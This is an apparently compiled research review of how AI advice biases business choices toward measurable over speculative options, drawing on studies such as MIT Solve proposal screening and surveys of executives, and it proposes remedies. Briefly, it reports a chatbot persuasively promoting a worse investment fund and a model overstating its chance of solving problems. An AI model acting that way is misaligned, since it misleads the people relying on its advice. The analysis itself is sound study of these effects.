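Legibility bias would not come from an instruction to deceive, and a model with it might argue less single-mindedly, but a client would still have to recognise a poor recommendation behind a fluent argument. The investors could have checked the advice with two multiplications, though many evidently did not. A board considering a speculative project has no such check. However, board members usually start with their own opinions, whereas few of the investors can have had strong feelings about two invented funds.

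### Executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

In an experiment described in the Harvard Business Review article *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia. Some then discussed the question with peers, while others consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to peers became more conservative and more accurate.

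The evidence for the change in optimism is more convincing than the evidence for the change in accuracy. Everyone forecast Nvidia's share price, so a single price movement decided which group did better. If the price had risen sharply instead, the optimists would have been more accurate. Showing that ChatGPT makes forecasts worse in general would require testing many companies on many dates.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer several explanations, including ChatGPT's reliance on past trends, people's deference to an apparent authority, and group pressure not to look naive, but the experiment did not separate their effects. The executives did not become more cautious, and their enthusiasm may reflect Nvidia's fame and long rise. That would fit the models' preference for well-known companies in the stock-picking experiments. A start-up that nobody has written about might not get the same boost.

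The rise in confidence resembles users' response to the what-if software of the 1990s, which they valued more than its results justified. Confidence matters whatever the forecast, because an executive who feels sure may stop looking for other evidence.

### When the advice contradicts the client

Advice can also lower confidence, even in people who reject it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 participants. Participants talked briefly in pairs, and each decided how much money to give the other. Each then predicted how much the other had given and rated their confidence in that prediction. Next, they saw an estimate labelled as AI and made a final prediction. No algorithm had analysed the conversation, and the researchers had set the estimate above or below the participant's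 first prediction.

Participants became less confident after receiving the advice, and those who rejected it lost more confidence. An executive who overrules a model could likewise keep backing a speculative project but with less conviction, perhaps approving a smaller budget or cancelling the project at the first setback. The weight of advice would then be zero, so a researcher who measured only the change in the estimate would miss the effect. However, the experiment had no group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence might have occurred anyway because participants had to think about their answer again.

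The researchers also looked at how well each person's confidence matched their accuracy. Among people whose confidence matched well, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence, which is a sensible way to use an adviser. Among people whose confidence matched poorly, it made less difference to whether they took the advice. People need feedback to learn when to trust their own judgement. Speculative projects rarely provide it, so even experienced executives may not know when to overrule a model on such projects.

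### How much executives trust AI

In August 2026, the research and media company Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI at work. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of executives, 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of workers who manage nobody said they trusted AI more than their own judgement. The sample included 503 executives, so the small difference between executives and managers could be due to chance, but the gap between both groups and other workers is much too large for that.

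Trusting AI more than oneself is a demanding standard. In a numerical estimate, it would mean a weight of advice above 0.5, which is more than people gave the algorithm on average in most of Logg's experiments. An executive who answered no might still give a model's advice a weight of 0.4, which is enough to change many decisions. The survey also left out people who don't use AI at work, who presumably trust it less.

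The result is hard to reconcile with that for the national security professionals, who gave little weight to any advice. One possible reason is that executives have to decide many questions outside their own field, where they are closer to Logg's lay participants than to her experts. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, points to pressure to answer many questions quickly. He adds that AI is better at executive summaries than at the specific problems that other workers more often face, so executives may see it at its best.

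Charter asked executives about trust but did not observe whether they followed AI advice on important decisions, and the reported question was general. Asking the same executives separately about a cost forecast and a long-term research bet would show whether their trust depends on how measurable the subject is.

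## Whether AI advice changes which options people find credible

Deciding whether an unproven idea deserves a hearing is very different from forecasting a share price or choosing a fund. An experiment at MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that supports social ventures, studied a much more similar decision. People screened real early-stage proposals with and without advice from GPT-4, and rejected more of them with the advice. It is less clear whether the additional rejections were mistakes.

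### Screening 48 health proposals

MIT Solve received 531 entries for its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. Its staff usually reject about half of the entries to a competition before outside judges see any. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues drew 48 of the 531 entries at random and had 228 people screen them. The screeners were 156 students and 72 staff, reviewers or affiliates of MIT Solve. Each judged 10 to 30 entries, with a countdown of two and a half minutes per entry, and together they made 3,002 decisions.

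A proposal had to meet five criteria. MIT Solve's staff regard three as objective: the venture must have at least a prototype, address the challenge and depend on technology. The other two, which they regard as subjective, are that the application is complete and intelligible, and that it is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

GPT-4 assessed every proposal against each criterion beforehand and recommended passing 20, rejecting 11 on objective grounds and rejecting 17 on subjective grounds. Each participant worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI, GPT-4's verdicts alone, or the verdicts with a narrative explanation for each. The verdicts were the same in both AI conditions, so any difference between the two comes from the explanations.

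The table shows the share of proposals that participants passed, calculated from the researchers' regression results.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on objective grounds | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Reject on subjective grounds | 76% | 56% | 45% |
| All proposals | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Across the two AI conditions, participants were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than they were without AI. Explanations added nothing when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal, and made no significant difference when it objected on objective grounds. When it objected on subjective grounds, explanations lowered the pass rate by a further 12 points. Experts and students responded similarly when GPT-4 recommended rejection, but an explained recommendation to pass raised the students' pass rate by about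 16 points and the experts' by only 3.

Without AI, people passed 76% of the proposals that GPT-4 rejected on subjective grounds and 78% of those it passed. GPT-4's subjective objections therefore had almost no connection with what people disliked when they judged alone. People still acted on many of these objections, especially those with a written reason.

Castelo and colleagues found that people trust algorithms less on subjective questions. When GPT-4 gave only verdicts, its objections fit that pattern, removing more than half of the passes on objective grounds but only about a quarter on subjective grounds. But when it also gave explanations, the reductions were much closer, at 48% and 42%. A fluent rationale may thus remove much of the distrust that would otherwise limit a model's influence over questions of judgement, which speculative projects usually depend on.

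### Whether people chose better proposals

In a separate exercise, MIT Solve judges rated the same 48 proposals for innovativeness, feasibility, impact and fit with the challenge. If advice improves screening, it should widen the gap in ratings between the proposals people pass and those they reject. The gap in innovativeness was 0.15 points without AI, 0.37 with verdicts alone and 0.31 with explanations. The gap in feasibility was 0.26, 0.42 and 0.44, in the same order. On these figures, both kinds of advice helped people pick proposals that the judges rated more highly. All 3,002 decisions concern the same 48 proposals, so the comparison is less precise than one might expect from that many decisions.

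The researchers' account of this result has changed between versions of the paper. The 2024 version ranks verdicts alone above both other conditions, although its own figures for feasibility slightly favour explanations. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues concluded that both AI conditions beat unaided screening, and that explanations made people more compliant without improving on the verdicts alone. The newest version, as Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, finds that verdicts improved decisions only when given without explanations.

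A change of measure may explain the difference. The 2024 version compares average ratings. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, by the consultancy Okoone, the newest version uses four experts' judgement as the benchmark and classes each decision as correct, a false positive (passing a proposal the experts would reject) or a false negative (rejecting one they would advance). Explanations reduced false positives and increased false negatives. Average ratings can still rise if the explanations lead people to reject more additional weak proposals than strong ones.

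### Good proposals that GPT-4 rejected

The most important result for legibility bias concerns GPT-4's mistakes. Lane and colleagues wrote in 2025 that explanations "may increase rejection of high-potential unconventional solutions". Wright quotes a firmer claim from the newest version of their paper, that explanations led people to follow rejections disproportionately, "substantially increasing false negatives".

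Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, explained why this happens in an interview for ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. The team looked at proposals that GPT-4 had rejected but experts rated highly. People overrode the rejection 80% of the time when they saw only the verdict and 40% of the time when they also saw an explanation.

The fall is far larger than the average effect of explanations, which lowered the pass rate from 56% to 45% across all the proposals that GPT-4 rejected on subjective grounds. If the figures are comparable, people who saw only a verdict could tell the good proposals from the rest and passed 80% of the good ones, while people who read an explanation could not tell them apart.

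MIT Solve usually has two people screen each proposal separately and discuss it only if they disagree. If each independently overrides a mistaken rejection 80% of the time, both will reject a good proposal 4% of the time, but this rises to 36% if each overrides it 40% of the time. A second screener therefore offers much less protection when both have read the same persuasive text.

Ayoubi did not report how many proposals were high-potential. There were at most 28, the number that GPT-4 rejected, and probably far fewer. About 21 people screened each proposal in each condition, so even five proposals would yield over 100 decisions per condition. The fall from 80% to 40% could therefore be far too large to be due to chance, even if it depended on one or two unusually convincing explanations.

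The number of high-potential proposals also determines what share of the extra rejections caused by explanations fell on them. Suppose that all the high-potential proposals were among the 17 that GPT-4 rejected on subjective grounds. At the average rates, one person screening all 17 would pass 9.5 with verdicts alone and 7.6 with explanations, or about two fewer. If four of the 17 were high-potential, they would account for 1.6 of the extra rejections, which is almost all of them. If only two were, they would account for 0.8, and most of the extra rejections would have fallen on weaker proposals.

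### Strictness or legibility bias

The rise in rejections is weak evidence about legibility bias, because the researchers designed GPT-4 to be strict. They instructed it to "let no solution not clearly meeting the criterion pass". They also failed any proposal that scored below 75% on any criterion. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it because MIT Solve wanted to remove more than half of the entries. A lower threshold would have produced more recommendations to pass, and people followed that kind of recommendation too. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* treats the extra rejections as a gain in rigour, which is fair if the organisation wanted a stricter screen.

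Strictness doesn't account for why explanations hurt good proposals so much, but legibility bias is only one possible reason. "High-potential" means that experts rated a proposal highly. A venture could earn that rating with a working product, clear evidence and quick results, and GPT-4 would then have rejected a legible option. The 2025 description adds "unconventional", but an unconventional idea need not have a distant payoff or unknown odds. The contest also required a prototype, so its ordinary rules should have excluded the most speculative ideas with or without AI.

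One part of GPT-4's instructions could have biased it against new ideas, which are often harder to explain than familiar ones. Under the prompt for the quality criterion, a proposal is not worth a reviewer's time if, after reading it, "you don't know what the solution is". This would also count against bad writing, which is presumably what MIT Solve intended.

The judges' ratings provide some evidence against a tilt toward legible proposals. Legibility bias should make people favour feasible proposals over innovative ones, but with AI advice the gap between the proposals people passed and those they rejected was wider on both measures. Adding explanations to the verdicts narrowed the gap in innovativeness from 0.37 to 0.31 and widened the gap in feasibility from 0.42 to 0.44. Both changes are in the direction expected from legibility bias, but they are too small to distinguish from chance.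 A better test would have someone rate how much evidence each proposal had and how soon it would pay off. There would be a tilt if explanations led people to reject a larger share of speculative proposals than of legible ones with equal expert ratings.

Okoone reports another explanation from the researchers, negativity bias, which is the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Rejecting a proposal also feels safe, since it commits no money and leaves things as they are. If so, a well-written case against any project would be persuasive. Speculative options could still suffer more than others, because it is easy to write a convincing list of things that might go wrong with them.

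### Whether people changed their minds

A participant who rejects a proposal on GPT-4's advice may find the idea less credible, or may be saving effort. In the newest version of the paper, the researchers favour the second account. In a passage that Wright quotes, they write that explanations work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Lane and colleagues (2025) also found that people complied more when an explanation was persuasive and when GPT-4's verdicts were consistent across the criteria.

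Mouse-click data in the 2024 version suggest that people who examine proposals more closely are less swayed by AI advice. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on objective grounds and explained why, it had less influence on people who clicked more. Among those who saw explanations, people who clicked more did not pass more of these proposals, but their decisions were closer to those of equally active people who had no AI. The researchers therefore overstate the result when they describe people who clicked more as more likely to override the advice. People also chose how much to click, so the link may reflect their doubts about a proposal rather than the effect of reading it closely.

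If the advice changed people's standards, the effect should have lasted after the advice stopped. The experiment could have shown this, because some participants worked with AI first and without it afterwards. Pass rates were about five points lower in the second half of a session, but that average combines every order of conditions, and people may have become tired or more selective with practice. To find out whether AI advice was changing its culture, a company would need to check what its managers thought of similar proposals months later.

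The time limit probably made people rely more on the explanations. A board that spends weeks on a large investment can check the reasons it is given. However, boards usually see only the proposals that pass a quick first screening, so they cannot reconsider the projects it rejected. Explanations can have similar effects outside innovation. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study of family doctors and lay people in which adding explanations to AI recommendations sometimes did more harm than good.

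### A different view of a venture, with no better foresight

GPT-4's verdicts in the MIT Solve experiment were fixed, and nobody could question them. Managers more often use a model to think a problem through. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, published in Strategy Science, reports an experiment closer to that situation. Its 348 participants compared start-ups and predicted which would be more successful. Some worked under time pressure and others did not, and some in each group used a language model.

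The researchers measured three features of how people represented the problem, that is, the simplified picture they used to judge a start-up: breadth, depth and consensus. A picture has breadth if it covers several kinds of consideration, and depth if it contains several points of the same kind. For example, someone who has noted a large domestic market adds depth by noting a large foreign one, and breadth by noting strong competition. Consensus is how closely a person's picture resembles everyone else's. The researchers expected time pressure to make people's pictures narrower and more alike, and a language model to make them broader, shallower and less alike.

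Both the model and the time pressure significantly changed how people pictured the start-ups, but neither significantly changed how accurately they predicted which would succeed. People who used the model also reported more information overload and felt less ownership of their ideas.

This does not show that the model had no effect on foresight. If each person's prediction was either right or wrong, a comparison of 174 people with the model and 174 without would reliably detect only a difference of about 15 percentage points or more. It could easily miss a gain or loss of five points, which would matter a great deal to an investor who makes hundreds of such decisions.

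Accuracy is also a poor measure of which options people take seriously. If the model moved ten people from a conventional start-up to an unusual one, and five of them were right to switch, the group's accuracy would stay the same even though its attitude to unusual start-ups had changed. Legibility bias could change what a company funds without lowering its average accuracy, because a speculative project that fails and a legible one that fails each count as one mistake.

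A model could plausibly help speculative options. Earlier work cited in the same paper found that people judging start-ups focus on what is easiest to see, such as customer appeal, and that a strategy course helped them notice other things. A model might have some of the same effect. But a speculative project often survives because one manager believes in it and defends it for years. If using a model makes people feel less ownership of their ideas, it might weaken that commitment, though the experiment did not follow participants long enough to test this.

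### Proposals written for an AI reader

People who want funding will eventually learn what an AI evaluator likes. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how this could change scientific research if authors and reviewers both responded to their own incentives. Its conclusion comes entirely from the model, not from measurements of what has happened.

In the model, authors choose between research designed for acceptance and exploratory research, which is less certain to win recognition. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on signs of quality that are easy to check. People and AI systems can do any of these. Authors gradually copy whichever kind of research brings greater rewards, and reviewers do the same with methods of assessment.

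Let y be the share of reviews that rely on proxies. The advantage to an author of acceptance-oriented research is:

α + βy

Here α is the advantage of acceptance-oriented research over exploratory research when every review is careful, and β is how much that advantage grows as proxy reviews replace careful ones. Suppose an accepted paper is worth 10 units to its author and exploratory research costs 2 units more to produce. Careful reviewers accept 50% of exploratory papers and 20% of acceptance-oriented ones, while proxy reviewers accept 35% and 45%, respectively. Then α is −1 and β is 4, so exploratory research has the higher net return until proxy reviews exceed 25% of all reviews. If AI tools widen the cost difference from 2 units to 2.5, the threshold falls to 12.5%, even though no reviewer has become less careful.

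Reviewers have a similar threshold. Relying on proxies saves them time, and saves more when papers written for acceptance add to their workload. Suppose it becomes worthwhile once 60% of authors write for acceptance. A field where 40% of authors do so and 15% of reviews rely on proxies is below both thresholds, so it drifts back towards exploration and careful review. A field that starts at 70% and 35% is above both, so it drifts towards writing for acceptance and reviewing by proxy. The same rules can therefore sustain two very different research cultures, and a field can get stuck in the worse one because neither authors nor reviewers gain by changing alone.

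With the cheaper AI tools, the first field is no longer clearly safe. Its share of proxy reviews, 15%, is now above the authors' threshold of 12.5%, so authors begin to write for acceptance while reviewers are still becoming more careful. The outcome depends on which group adapts faster. Liu and colleagues also show that temporary support for careful review can have a lasting effect if it moves a field past the boundary between the two outcomes, while a smaller reform may fail completely.

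Some of the model's conditions hold in practice. ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which rewording a paper without changing its content altered its score from AI reviewers, so authors can benefit from tailoring their writing to those reviewers. They also cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which people tended to select the proposals that human raters found more novel, while GPT-4o did not. But nobody has measured α, β or the values that govern reviewers, and Liu and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrative.

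The direction of the drift would depend on what the evaluator rewards. An AI judge that gave high marks to ideas that merely sounded novel, as one did in Jiang's experiment, would encourage authors to sound bold. One that penalised missing evidence, like the British fund's screening tool, would encourage them to supply figures. Some of this is useful, since a sponsor who looks for evidence may find it or discover that the project is a bad idea. But once every proposal contains an impressive figure, those figures no longer help anyone choose between proposals.

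Inside a company, the same incentives could have a less visible effect. A research manager whose speculative proposals keep failing an AI screen may stop writing them. An experiment like the one at MIT Solve cannot detect this, because it starts with submitted proposals. The company's pass rate would remain stable while the range of ideas narrowed. This effect is inferred from incentives, not observed, but a company could investigate it by comparing the proposals it received before and after introducing the screen.

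### Many firms with the same few advisers

One company's mistake matters less if its competitors make different ones. A speculative technology needs only one backer to get a trial, and it is less likely to find one if every potential backer consults the same model.

Suppose 20 firms are each considering a new technology, and each has a 10% chance of backing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If they all follow the same AI model's recommendation, which has a 10% chance of being favourable, that chance falls to 10%. If ten follow the model and ten decide for themselves, it is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%. The average number of firms backing the technology is two in every case, because all the firms that follow the model back the technology together when the recommendation is favourable. A model that favours new technologies as often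 as the firms do can therefore still reduce the number of technologies that anyone tries.

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* cites Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) for the idea that people who rely on the same algorithm tend to make similar decisions. The most closely related measurements it cites are from research on writing. In a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, people who wrote with a language model produced texts that were more creative and enjoyable, but also more similar to each other.

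The same paper gives reasons why strategy might be different. Users can prompt a model for varied answers, and developers can design it to provide them. People who read the same pitch also tend to notice the same obvious features, so a model could make their views more diverse by pointing out less obvious features. The researchers therefore predicted that using a model would lower consensus.

Shared advice would also matter less if firms often overruled it or if the model's answers varied between runs. At MIT Solve, people with AI advice agreed with GPT-4 about three-quarters of the time, compared with 54% for people without it. People with advice still often disagreed with it, but they were least likely to do so when it rejected a good proposal and explained why.

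Companies also give a model different facts about their markets, finances and staff. These should lead to different recommendations, but in the experiments by Romasanta and colleagues, such details had little effect on what the models recommended.

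## How to compare measurable and speculative options fairly

To compare the options fairly, a company can change how it describes them, how it questions the model, when people see the advice, and how it commits the money. Each of these remedies has a drawback. Researchers have tested few of them on strategic choices, so most of the evidence comes from shopping, medicine and forecasting.

### Using the same format for every option

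Chang and colleagues found quantification fixation in people when only one of the two attributes had a number, so describing every attribute in the same format should prevent it. This should also help with a model that has the same weakness, but nobody appears to have tested that.

A company that insists on numbers everywhere will have to invent some of them, but using only words discards information. If a memo calls option B "unlikely to succeed but potentially very lucrative", the reader cannot tell whether its chance of success is above the 9.3% it needs to beat option A. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* reports the researchers' advice that presenters stress the magnitude of whatever they cannot quantify. That may suit a doctor explaining quality of life to a patient, but in a company the presenter is often the project's sponsor, who may have an interest in overstating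 the benefits.

### Giving ranges instead of single estimates

A range shows whether the uncertainty is large enough to affect the decision. With a 12% chance of success, B beats A if its payoff is more than about $154M. Any payoff between $180M and $220M favours B, while a range of $140M to $260M could favour either option.

Models tend to give ranges that are too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models to forecast 1,000 quantities that became known only after the models' training data ended. The models could search older news articles, and had to give ranges that would contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained it 79% of the time, and those from DeepSeek v3.2 did so 61.5% of the time. Most models exceeded 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but fell below 65% when it was above 100,000.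 If the same is true of forecasts about money, models may be most overconfident about the largest payoffs.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) found a worse shortfall with statistics on health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, and more reasoning did not reliably help. A statistical correction brought that share close to 95% in most cases. It uses questions with known answers to work out how much wider the ranges need to be. Suppose a model estimates B's payoff at $200M, with a range of $180M to $220M. If 95% of its past errors were no larger than 1.5 times the width of its stated range, the corrected range is $200M plus or minus $60M, which is too wide to settle the choice. The correction needs a record of similar estimates and their outcomes, and a company is more likely to have one for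 plant refits than for new chemistry.

Ranges can also deter readers. If a memo gives A's chance of success as 90% and B's as 3% to 20%, an ambiguity-averse reader may dwell on the 3%. Giving a range and an average for both options would at least present them in the same format.

### Reversing the order and asking for separate cases

The easiest remedy for order effects is to ask the model again with the options reversed. Order changed many of the models' choices between strategies, and it also matters in longer lists. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* extended its shopping test to three products and found that listing a product first lowered its chance of selection by 16 to 37 percentage points across six models. With three options, three of the six possible orders are enough to put each option in every position once.

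If the model's answer changes when the order of the options is reversed, the company should treat the model as having made no recommendation. Reversing the order does not address legibility bias, because a model that favours option A because it has figures will pick A in either position.

A model that compares two options in one answer may also settle on one early and dismiss the other in a sentence. A user can prevent this by asking for the strongest case for each option in a separate conversation, with the same length limit, and then comparing the two. This remedy seems to be untested for strategic advice, and a model can still argue well for a poor option, as the chatbot that promoted the worse fund did.

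People also may not benefit from seeing several possibilities. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, had 228 American critical care physicians choose treatments for difficult cases. A system trained on patient records gave some a single recommendation, others two or three options to consider, and others a list of options to avoid. The table shows how often the physicians chose a treatment that a panel of experts considered optimal.

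| Advice | Optimal choices |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% |

The only statistically significant difference was between showing one recommendation and showing options to avoid. The single recommendation was often poor, and physicians who always followed it would have chosen an optimal treatment only 32% of the time. When the advice was weak, many chose a similar but better treatment. Those who saw options to consider tended to pick one of them whether or not they were good, and a few found the conflicting suggestions confusing. Two equally persuasive cases could have the same effects on a board, so it would help to ask the model what evidence would decide between them.

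### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

A manager who writes down an estimate before consulting a model is less likely to start from the model's figure. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports that timing affects anchoring, with people's estimates staying closer to an anchor they saw before the background information than to one they saw afterwards.

Making an estimate before seeing the AI's gives only partial protection against being swayed by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already made their own assessment still moved about halfway towards the AI's figure on average. That is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the person, but the shift seemed larger under time pressure.

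*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning et al., 2025) compared the two sequences by having 70 physicians diagnose difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who recorded their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The group that saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about 9 points. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so physicians who kept to their own first answers risked a lower score.

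In the trial, physicians who went first pasted their opinion into the chat, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering it. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list still contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen them. A manager should therefore keep the first estimate where the model can't read it. The recorded estimate may be most useful later, when the company can check whether its managers or the model came closer to the actual result. Recording it won't remove any legibility bias in the estimate itself.

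### Paying for a pilot first

So far the example has treated B as a single decision to spend $10M. Many speculative projects can proceed in stages, so that a company pays a little to learn more before committing the rest. Suppose B's chance of success is 7%, and a $1M pilot can show whether it will succeed. A perfect pilot would identify every success and every failure. A more realistic one might pass 80% of the projects that would succeed and wrongly pass 20% of those that would fail. If the pilot takes no time, so that the payoff still arrives in six years, the values in millions of dollars are:

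Commit now: (0.07 × 126) − 10 ≈ −1.2

Perfect pilot: 0.07 × (126 − 10) − 1 ≈ 7.1

Imperfect pilot: (0.056 × 126) − (0.242 × 10) − 1 ≈ 3.6

In the last line, 0.056 is the chance that B would succeed and also passes the pilot (80% of 7%). The total chance that B passes is 0.242, which includes the 20% of failures that pass by mistake.

Without the pilot, B is a loss. With it, B is worth more than A's $1.7M. The imperfect pilot lowers the chance of success B needs to beat A from 9.3% to about 4.9%. A pilot helps A much less. Even a perfect one would save the company $10M only one time in ten, and that average saving of $1M would only cover the pilot's cost. An adviser that considers only immediate commitment therefore undervalues B but not A, even if it weighs numbers, delay and evidence correctly. Asking the model to value each option with and without a first stage corrects this.

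The calculation depends on the pilot's accuracy. If the pilot classified successes and failures correctly only 69% of the time, B would be worth no more than A, and at 60% the pilot would barely pay for itself. Delay matters less in this example. If the pilot delayed everything else by a year, the value would fall from $3.6M to $3.3M. It would fall to A's level if the delay also reduced B's payoff by a quarter, perhaps because a competitor got there first.

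AI advice may discourage pilots. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses mathematically how advice can improve or worsen people's decisions by changing what further information they gather. In the example, the imperfect pilot loses money if B's chance of success is below about 3.2%. A manager who accepted a model's estimate of 2% would skip the pilot and never learn whether the estimate was wrong. Running a pilot also means admitting that nobody knows the answer yet. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice withheld judgement less often, even when the advice was wrong and accurate answers earned a reward.

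The company must also stop when the pilot fails. People often continue because they have already spent money, a habit known as the sunk cost fallacy. If the company went ahead after a third of failed pilots, B's value would drop from $3.6M to $1.7M, the same as A's.

### Direct answers or reflective questions

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, reports an experiment on four biases, including the sunk cost fallacy. The experiment ran in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no AI. A second could choose to consult a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth had to use a version that the researchers had instructed to ask open questions that would help people reflect, and not to give answers.

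In the sunk cost test, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then heard of a better room that was free. The outcome bias test checked whether one unlucky trip put people off the more reliable route to an airport. In the decoy test, some people saw an extra magazine subscription that was clearly worse than another at the same price. The table shows the size of each bias in percentage points, calculated from BIT's regression results.

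| Bias | No AI | Click to consult | Required to consult | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Decoy effect | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

The fourth test measured anchoring with a question about daily births in the United States. Replacing a low anchor with a high one raised the median answer by about 24,000 among people without AI, but by only about 2,000 among people who had to consult the ordinary chatbot.

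The reflective chatbot did not significantly reduce any of the four biases. Its one clear effect was to make people's answers to two versions of a separate moral dilemma, about a runaway train, more consistent. Only 65% of the people assigned to the chatbot finished the experiment, compared with 94% of those without AI. BIT warns that some results could shrink or reverse under worst-case assumptions about the people who left.

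This experiment gives little support for using reflective questions to counter legibility bias, although they are appealing because they leave the judgement to the person. Direct answers worked better when the model knew the right answer, but they also made the decoy effect worse. In BIT's trials, the chatbot identified the decoy and then recommended the subscription the decoy was meant to promote. A model with legibility bias could similarly describe the bias accurately and still pass it on. The benefit did not last, since the groups did not differ significantly on two similar questions that everyone answered without AI.

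### Reserving money for long shots

A company can set aside part of its budget for speculative projects, so that they compete only with each other. If an AI model underrates all of these projects by the same proportion, it will still rank them correctly. This approach seems to be untested with AI advice, and the company still has to decide how much to reserve.

The board also has to judge the results patiently. Ten independent projects like B, each with a 12% chance of success, would have a total expected value of about $51M, but there is a 28% chance that all ten would fail. A board that saw ten failures might abolish a sensible reserve. But managers who must spend the reserve may fund projects that don't deserve it. If the true chance of success were 5%, each project would lose $3.7M on average. Letting managers return unspent money would limit these losses, as would spending some of the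 reserve on pilots.

### Getting more options onto the list

A fair comparison can only include ideas that someone has proposed. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can give people more ideas to choose from. They gave 148 teams of three students 40 minutes to design products that combined two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map. Teams that could use DeepSeek V3.2 while searching for ideas had about 20 to choose from, compared with 4 for teams without AI. Experts gave the proposals from these AI-assisted teams an average creativity score of 4.88, compared with 4.39 for teams without AI.

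Other teams had the same model for the same 15 minutes, but only after they had begun selecting. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, but their average score of 4.52 was not detectably better. Huang and colleagues think that ideas from early access had to compete for a place, while those from late access were submitted without much comparison. Which timing did better also depends on how one scores a set of proposals. Early access scored 0.36 points higher on the average proposal and 0.22 higher on the best one. Late access scored higher on the total, but that difference could be chance. For a company looking for one outstanding success, the best proposal's score matters most.

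The larger pool came mostly from the model, and the number of ideas that teams drafted themselves fell from 3.9 to 1.3. The study measured creativity, so it doesn't show whether the extra ideas were more speculative, meaning that their payoffs were more distant or uncertain.

AI advice can also narrow the options people consider. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) cites earlier research in which shopping agents led people to consider fewer alternatives and focus on the top of the list. A manager who wants a wider choice should therefore ask for more options before asking for a recommendation.

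### Correcting for a bias that is not there

Using one format, reversing the order and considering a pilot do little harm if the model is unbiased. Raising its estimates for speculative projects is riskier, because this assumes the estimates are too low. Suppose a model correctly puts B's chance of success at 8%, and the company increases this by half to offset a suspected legibility bias. B then appears to be worth $5.1M instead of its true value of $0.1M, so the company chooses B and gives up the $1.7M it would have made from A.

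The error would be worse if the model already favored novelty, as some AI judges of research ideas did. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a leading model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open math conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). The estimates were still useful for ranking, since a problem it solved had a higher estimate than one it didn't about 71% of the time. If a model overstated business prospects by the same factor of six, an estimate of 12% for B would mean a true chance of 2%, and funding the project would lose $7.5M on average. Any upward correction to the estimates would lead to more projects like this being funded.

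Before correcting a model's estimates, a company could use its own records to check whether they tend to be too high or too low. It could give the model old proposals without names or dates, ask for each one's chance of success, and compare the estimates with what happened, separately for legible and speculative projects. Rejected projects would have no outcomes to compare, and a small company may have pursued too few projects for a useful test. With 20 speculative projects and a true success rate of 10%, anywhere from zero to four successes would be unsurprising, so the company could not tell whether an estimate of 5% was too low or one of 15% was too high.
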